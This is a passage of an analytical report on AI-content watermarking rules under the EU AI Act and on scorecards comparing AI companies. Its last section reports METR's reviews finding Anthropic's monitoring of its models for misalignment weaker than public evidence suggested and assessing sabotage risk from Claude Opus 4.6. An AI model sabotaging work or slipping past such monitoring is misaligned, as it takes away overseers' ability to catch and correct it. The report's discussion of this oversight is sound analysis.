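- **A shared detector.** A group of companies builds one that recognises all their marks and lets other signatories join.

They may also use another method that works comparably well.

A signpost would also reduce false alarms from running several detectors. If 100 detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1 percent and their errors were independent, 63 percent of unmarked pictures would get at least one false flag. With a rate of one in a million, the share would be 0.01 percent, so a common access method that queries every company needs very accurate detectors. A signpost avoids most of those checks, but someone could remove it or copy it onto another picture. The code requires safeguards against such misuse but does not specify them.

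Some companies may meet the marking rules by sharing a watermark. In Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in spreading interoperable watermarking based on SynthID. A widely shared method would make checking simpler, but a successful attack on it could affect many companies at once.

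### Who signed, and what signing proves

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). There were 266 signatories in all, so 56 had signed both. Signatories to the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or Adobe.

Companies that only supply marking or detection tools can also sign, so we cannot tell from the first figure how many AI developers have agreed to mark their output. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and many small consultancies.

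Signing mainly changes how a company shows that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures. A company that chooses other methods must show that they are adequate, and according to Commission guidance, different national authorities will assess them individually. A small developer selling in many countries would have good reason to sign just to avoid those assessments.

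The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its legal duties, so an authority could still find that a signatory's watermark was too weak. The Commission is less cautious and promotes the code as a "legally certain pathway to guarantee and demonstrate compliance".

A company that signs the code commits to following it, but outsiders still have to test the output to see whether it does. Companies must test their marks before releasing a system and regularly afterwards, using their own benchmarks until the field agrees on common ones. They must give authorities their compliance documents on request, but the code does not require them to publish their error rates. A teacher or newsroom deciding how much to trust a detector may therefore not know how often it is wrong.

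### The end of the transition on 2 December

Systems that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply with the marking rule immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. The delay applied only to providers' marks, so from August a newspaper had to label any deepfake it published, even one it had made with an older generator.

The maximum fine for breaking the marking rule is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. For small and medium-sized companies, and for somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two. A large company with €2 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with €5 million up to €150,000.

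The maximum fine of 7 percent applies to a separate ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) points out. Some news reports mistakenly gave it as the maximum for missing marks. The ban took effect on the same day as the marking rules.

Mistral began marking its output on 2 December, according to *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026). It puts watermarks in text and generated speech and adds C2PA records to files such as PDFs and MP3s. It does not mark computer code, transcriptions or text extracted from scanned documents. Mistral cites the Commission's guidelines as the basis for exempting code. The exemption makes sense because detectors do little better than guessing on short programs.

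Three companies have now applied the same rule to text quite differently:

| Company | Where it watermarks text |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worldwide |
| OpenAI | In ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and for business customers who opt in |
| Mistral | Always in its own product, Vibe, and on request for developers who build on its models |

Mistral's default for developers leaves part of the marking to its customers. If a travel company builds a chatbot on Mistral's model and offers it under its own name, the company would normally be the chatbot's provider and have to ensure that its text is marked. It can use Mistral's watermark, but has to know about the duty and request the watermark.

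The authorities were still getting organised. According to 凤凰网, Poland's AI office started work on 28 October and was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, order them to fix or stop using a system, and impose fines. The rules had begun nearly three months before the office opened, so if it was the first, enforcement has probably been uneven across the EU. Common technical standards for marks and detectors were also unfinished on 2 December, so a company could reasonably be unsure what its authority would accept.

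### Generator, platform or user

The duties that took effect in California in August apply to the company whose AI generates a picture, not to the person who posts it or the platform that shows it. Before the September rewrite, they applied only to providers with at least a million monthly users. The original act did not cover text, so it would not have required a watermark in Claude's replies.

The EU also places the first duty on the provider, but adds one for deployers, meaning organisations that use AI in their work. Someone who makes a deepfake purely for private purposes is not a deployer. Article 50 does not separately require platforms to read marks or show labels on what their users post.

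China's rules spread marking and labelling duties more widely, across AI providers, platforms and users, as Paul Friedl, a critic of the EU code, explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). India puts the main responsibility for detection on the platforms and other services that spread content.

Platforms can remove the marks that generators add, as they did with the record OpenAI added to the Sora video. A duty on generators alone cannot prevent this. Under a rule like China's, which places a duty on platforms, a regulator could hold them responsible for the removal. But platforms would have to check enormous numbers of uploads, including many from generators that add no marks, and a cautious platform might label real photographs as AI-generated to avoid a penalty.

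A duty on users to label AI content works mostly on honest users. It might remind an estate agent to disclose that AI furnished the living room in a photo, but someone who fakes a kidnapping video to extort money will not label it. Users are also the hardest of the three for a regulator to find, especially when they are anonymous or abroad.

### Evidence of compliance

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 (38 percent). Versions of the study give either 8 or 18 percent for deepfake labelling, which would be four or nine generators. These results do not show a breach of Article 50, because its duties had not begun. The act also makes deployers responsible for deepfake labels, and the code only encourages providers to offer a button that adds one.

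In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS carried out the first comprehensive census of companies' detectors. They chose 13 companies with enough monthly traffic to fall under California's law: Adobe, ElevenLabs, Google, HeyGen, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Suno, Synthesia, TikTok and xAI. They left out Anthropic because Claude does not generate photorealistic images or video.

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of those that did, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own AI tool. The census included 243 tests.

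The missing detectors are a more serious finding than the failed accuracy tests. A detector failed if it missed a single image, but one that finds 99 percent of its company's pictures could still be very useful to the public. The census also tested the easiest detection task, since each company knows exactly how it marks its own pictures.

Indicator describes the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of current law. That seems fair for California, where the act required large providers to offer a tool from 2 August. The case under EU law was weaker in August because older systems had until December to comply. The EU code also lets companies share a detector or publish a specification that others can use to build one, so lacking a dedicated tool would not automatically break its rules. Repeating the census after 2 December would give much better evidence about compliance in the EU.

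Seven of the 13 companies were missing from the list of providers that had signed the EU code by November: Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI. These need not be the same seven that lacked a detector, since a company can run a detector without signing the code, or sign it and be late in building one.

### Open detectors and people who want to deceive

Friedl approves of the two layers of marks and the ban on tampering in companies' terms of use. His main worry is that the code makes detectors for images, audio and video public by default, which lets deceivers test altered fakes until one passes. He argues that determined deceivers have the most to gain from these media, and would restrict access to the detectors to vetted users where the stakes are high.

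In the code, Bontcheva and colleagues let companies restrict access to their text detectors because unreliable results could mislead people. Friedl would also restrict access to reliable detectors if they could help an attacker. The two criteria can lead to opposite decisions about an image detector that is accurate but risky to open.

The code offers some protection against repeated attempts by encouraging companies to limit how many requests a user can make. If an attacker needed 1,000 attempts and each account allowed 20 a day, one account would take 50 days, though the attacker could open more accounts. Companies may also give the public a simple answer and reserve detailed results for experts. An attacker learns much less from "mark found" than from a score that falls slightly with every change.

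Closing a detector to the public would not stop a deceiver who uses an open model without a watermark, and the family with the flood picture would have to rely on a fact-checker who may never see it. Public access therefore seems the better default for images. The objection to public access is stronger when a deceiver needs the quality of a leading company's generator, because the image then carries a mark, and he could use an unlimited public detector to check whether he had removed it.

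Friedl also criticises the code for making forensic detection optional. Forensic detection looks for traces that AI generation leaves in content, so it needs no mark. The drafters left it optional because they did not consider it mature enough to meet the act's requirements. Friedl agrees that it is less reliable, but points out that it may be the only option when someone has stripped the mark or used a generator that never added one.

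Both are right about the technology, and the better answer may depend on who sees the result. An unreliable forensic tool could lead the public to dismiss a real war photograph as fake, but an investigator who treats the result as a reason to look further could still learn from it. The code already lets companies limit such tools to vetted experts. The EU could require the largest providers to help build them without making the results public, which would answer much of his objection.

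### One rule for every kind of deception

Friedl's deeper objection is that Article 50 itself treats detection as a technical problem with one general solution, although a faked voice in a phone scam, a political deepfake and a flood of low-quality AI videos cause different harms. A bank might delay a transfer after a suspicious call, while a platform might label a political video or recommend it less. A watermark does not determine which response is appropriate, and it may never reach the person who has to decide.

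The criticism applies more to marking than to labelling. Deployers have to label only deepfakes and unreviewed text on public matters, and the rule is lighter for satire and art. Marking is nearly universal, with good reason, because the company behind a generator cannot know how people will use a picture later. A film designer might make the flooded high street for a storyboard, and a stranger might post it as news a year afterwards. If the company had marked only pictures that looked deceptive when they were made, it might have missed this one.

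Someone still has to act on the mark, so Friedl wants a permanent, regulator-led forum where AI companies, platforms, researchers and others would have to work together. The code sets up task forces but only encourages signatories to join. Members of a mandatory forum could agree, for instance, that platforms will read the two versions of C2PA records that caused problems for Pinterest. The forum would probably also need the power to set deadlines, because meetings alone would not make a platform show a label.

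Google signed the code with reservations of its own. Massin argues that adding complex rules while the technology is still changing could undermine the EU's goals of competitiveness and simplification. The code reduces this risk somewhat by letting companies use a different technique, or even a single one, if they can prove that it works just as well. The European Commission also plans to review the code at least every two years, according to its Q&A, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies can adopt a better watermark without waiting for a review, which matters because two years is a long time in this field.

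Google is also concerned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. The risk comes from visible labels, because nobody sees the hidden marks that Google must add as a provider. The flood picture might carry the newspaper's EU icon, a logo from the image generator and a notice from Instagram, each with slightly different wording. Platforms could avoid some of this confusion by adopting the EU icon, as the code encourages them to do. For now, missing labels are the larger problem, because two-thirds of the AI posts in Indicator's first platform audit did not get a correct label.

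## Comparing companies: scorecards and outside reviews

Unlike Indicator's audits, which tested a single practice, scorecards cover many and let readers compare companies at a glance. Most rely on what the companies publish, so their evidence is mainly the companies' own statements, which are the lowest grade of evidence.

### The White House promises as 30 questions

The companies that made the White House commitments never had to report back. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined last, in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Leaks, press reports and outside tests did not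 count.

Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They gave the same answer in 76 percent of the 480 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The wording of the promises caused much of the disagreement, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI the highest at 83 percent and Apple the lowest at 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September.

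### The scores for weight security and marking

Model weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. A company could earn three points, for keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and giving access only to staff who need it. The average is 17 percent in the study's abstract but 23 percent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies with no points but the table gives all three.

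A company could gain or lose a point over a single phrase. Anthropic missed the point for limiting access because its policy described access controls without specifically mentioning the model weights. Google earned the point by stating that only necessary staff have access for business purposes, although the researchers' note on that statement does not mention weights either.

Marking had the highest average, at 92 percent. The commitment covers only audio and visual content, and a company whose main models produce neither received all four points automatically. The eight companies whose main models do produce audio or visual content averaged about 84 percent.

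The automatic points also raise overall scores, and they help the weakest companies most. Inflection earned 11 of the 30 points, four of them for not making pictures or sound. Without those four questions, its score falls from 37 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's falls from 80 to 77 percent.

### Meta's full marks for marking

Meta, which does generate pictures, also received all four points for marking. But in Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the content from Meta's AI tools, because they did not read the kind of mark it carried.

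Meta's tools may have changed in the 15 months between the scoring and the audit. But an audit like Indicator's would not have affected the score even if it had come out in time, because only the companies' own documents counted. Under such a rule, a company can earn the point by announcing a mark that hardly any platform reads, but not by reliably marking every picture without writing about it.

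The same applies to detectors. Fifteen of the 16 companies earned the point for offering a tool that recognises their own content, about half of them automatically. However, the later census by Indicator and WITNESS found no dedicated public detector at seven of 13 companies.

### The argument for counting only public evidence

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without publishing any evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. But they argue that the companies made these promises in public and can raise their scores by publishing more.

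A stronger reply is that outsiders cannot rely on a practice the company has never described, because the company could drop it without their noticing. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude some insiders, readers could spot the change only because the earlier text was public.

This is a good reason to give no credit for silence. Even so, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so Meta's zero for weight security does not prove that its weights are unprotected.

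For each of the three points on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably publish more without helping attackers. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what evidence would satisfy them, and suggest that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

### Disclosure of training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index sets out to measure disclosure, so it has less trouble with the gap between what companies say and what they do. The latest edition covers 13 companies and has 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of them on training data. Companies disclosed little about how they acquired their data and even less about what was in it, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025):

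| Company | How it acquired the data (12 indicators) | Size, make-up and outside access (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **31%** | **15%** |

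Without IBM, the averages would be 25 and 8 percent. IBM was also the only company to name its main sources of licensed data. IBM shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, although it may have less to lose than OpenAI. It sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions about data than consumers do, and it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at just $10 million.

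The average score on all 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The test became harder in 2025, so the fall does not by itself show that companies became much more secretive. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added companies that disclose very little, such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14.

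Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to seven. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. New questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. After the researchers sent out their first results, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, about a quarter of the final average.

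For six companies that did not submit reports, the team searched public documents by hand and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and people found information that the agent had missed on eight. Either search alone would therefore probably have given some companies zeros they did not deserve.

Weight security looks better in the Index than in the White House study. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft of their weights, but Wan and colleagues explain that the Index prompted some of these disclosures. A company could have gained this point without improving its security. The disclosures are still useful because outsiders can now hold the companies to them.

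### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of topics, including whistleblowing and military use. Its summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

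Only two indicators directly concern users' data and marking:

- **User privacy** covers how well a company protects users' data from extraction, exposure or inappropriate use by its models. The evidence includes whether it trains on users' chats by default. Alibaba, for instance, offers no way to opt out.
- **Watermarking** covers whether a company marks its output in a way that others can detect.

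Both belong to the Current Harms domain, along with seven other indicators, including safety benchmarks and military use. If the experts weighted all nine equally, these two would together make up less than 4 percent of a company's overall grade. The institute praises Google DeepMind for strong watermarking, but the company still got a C in this domain. The evidence in the appendix is therefore more useful than the grade for judging which company marks its content best.

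The institute does not grade the security of model weights because companies disclose too little about it. Wang and colleagues scored the same lack of disclosure as zero. Leaving the subject out is fairer to a company whose security is good but undisclosed, though it gives companies less reason to disclose anything about their security.

A separate indicator on incidents relies less on companies' statements. Security researchers found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek locked it within about half an hour of the researchers' first message but never replied. Hackers also stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, which said its core systems and users' data were unaffected. Such incidents are better evidence about security than a policy is, but they count only against companies whose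 failures become public.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on some of the issues on which it grades companies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. The report also urges Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment to pause.

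A company could protect its users' data very well and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about superintelligence. The effect is probably small, since with equal weights the superintelligence statement would make up less than 2 percent of the overall grade. The outside panel adds some independence, though at least one member, David Krueger, has campaigned on similar concerns and initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. The institute publishes everything it gave the panel, so readers can check the evidence.

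### Different questions, different rankings

The three scorecards give quite different impressions of the same companies:

| Company | White House promises kept (evidence to the end of 2024) | Disclosure of how it acquired training data (2025) | AI Safety Index, overall (evidence to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 8% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 25% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 33% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 33% | D+ |
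| IBM | 53% | 100% | Not covered |
| Mistral | Not covered | 0% | F |
| xAI | Not covered | 0% | F |

Scorecards rank AI companies differently, so a company can usually find one that rates it well. OpenAI scored highest on the White House promises but disclosed almost nothing about where its training data came from. IBM disclosed all the information about its data that the Transparency Index covers, but earned no points for securing its model weights in the White House study. The AI Accountability Lab's grades for the EU data summaries produce a different order again, with OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic on transparency.

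The results are more consistent for the lowest-scoring companies. Mistral and xAI scored zero for data disclosure and failed the AI Safety Index. This partly reflects how little they publish, since the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, says it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

### A review from inside Anthropic

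A reviewer with inside access can sometimes test that assumption. In October 2026 METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's latest risk report, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities.

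A reviewer scoring Anthropic from the public version would have had no reason to mark the monitoring down. The withheld material could also have made Anthropic look better, and an outside reader can't tell whether it would have helped or hurt.

Reviews of this kind can also cover a company's corrections to its own reports. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both and explained how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026).

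The public still has to trust the reviewer, because it cannot see the withheld examples. A short statement about redactions at least lets readers know whether anything important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside companies, states that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted.

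Inside access is also much harder to extend to a whole industry than a search of public documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in the pilot, have the four highest grades in the AI Safety Index. The companies outsiders know least about, such as xAI and Mistral, did not take part in the pilot.
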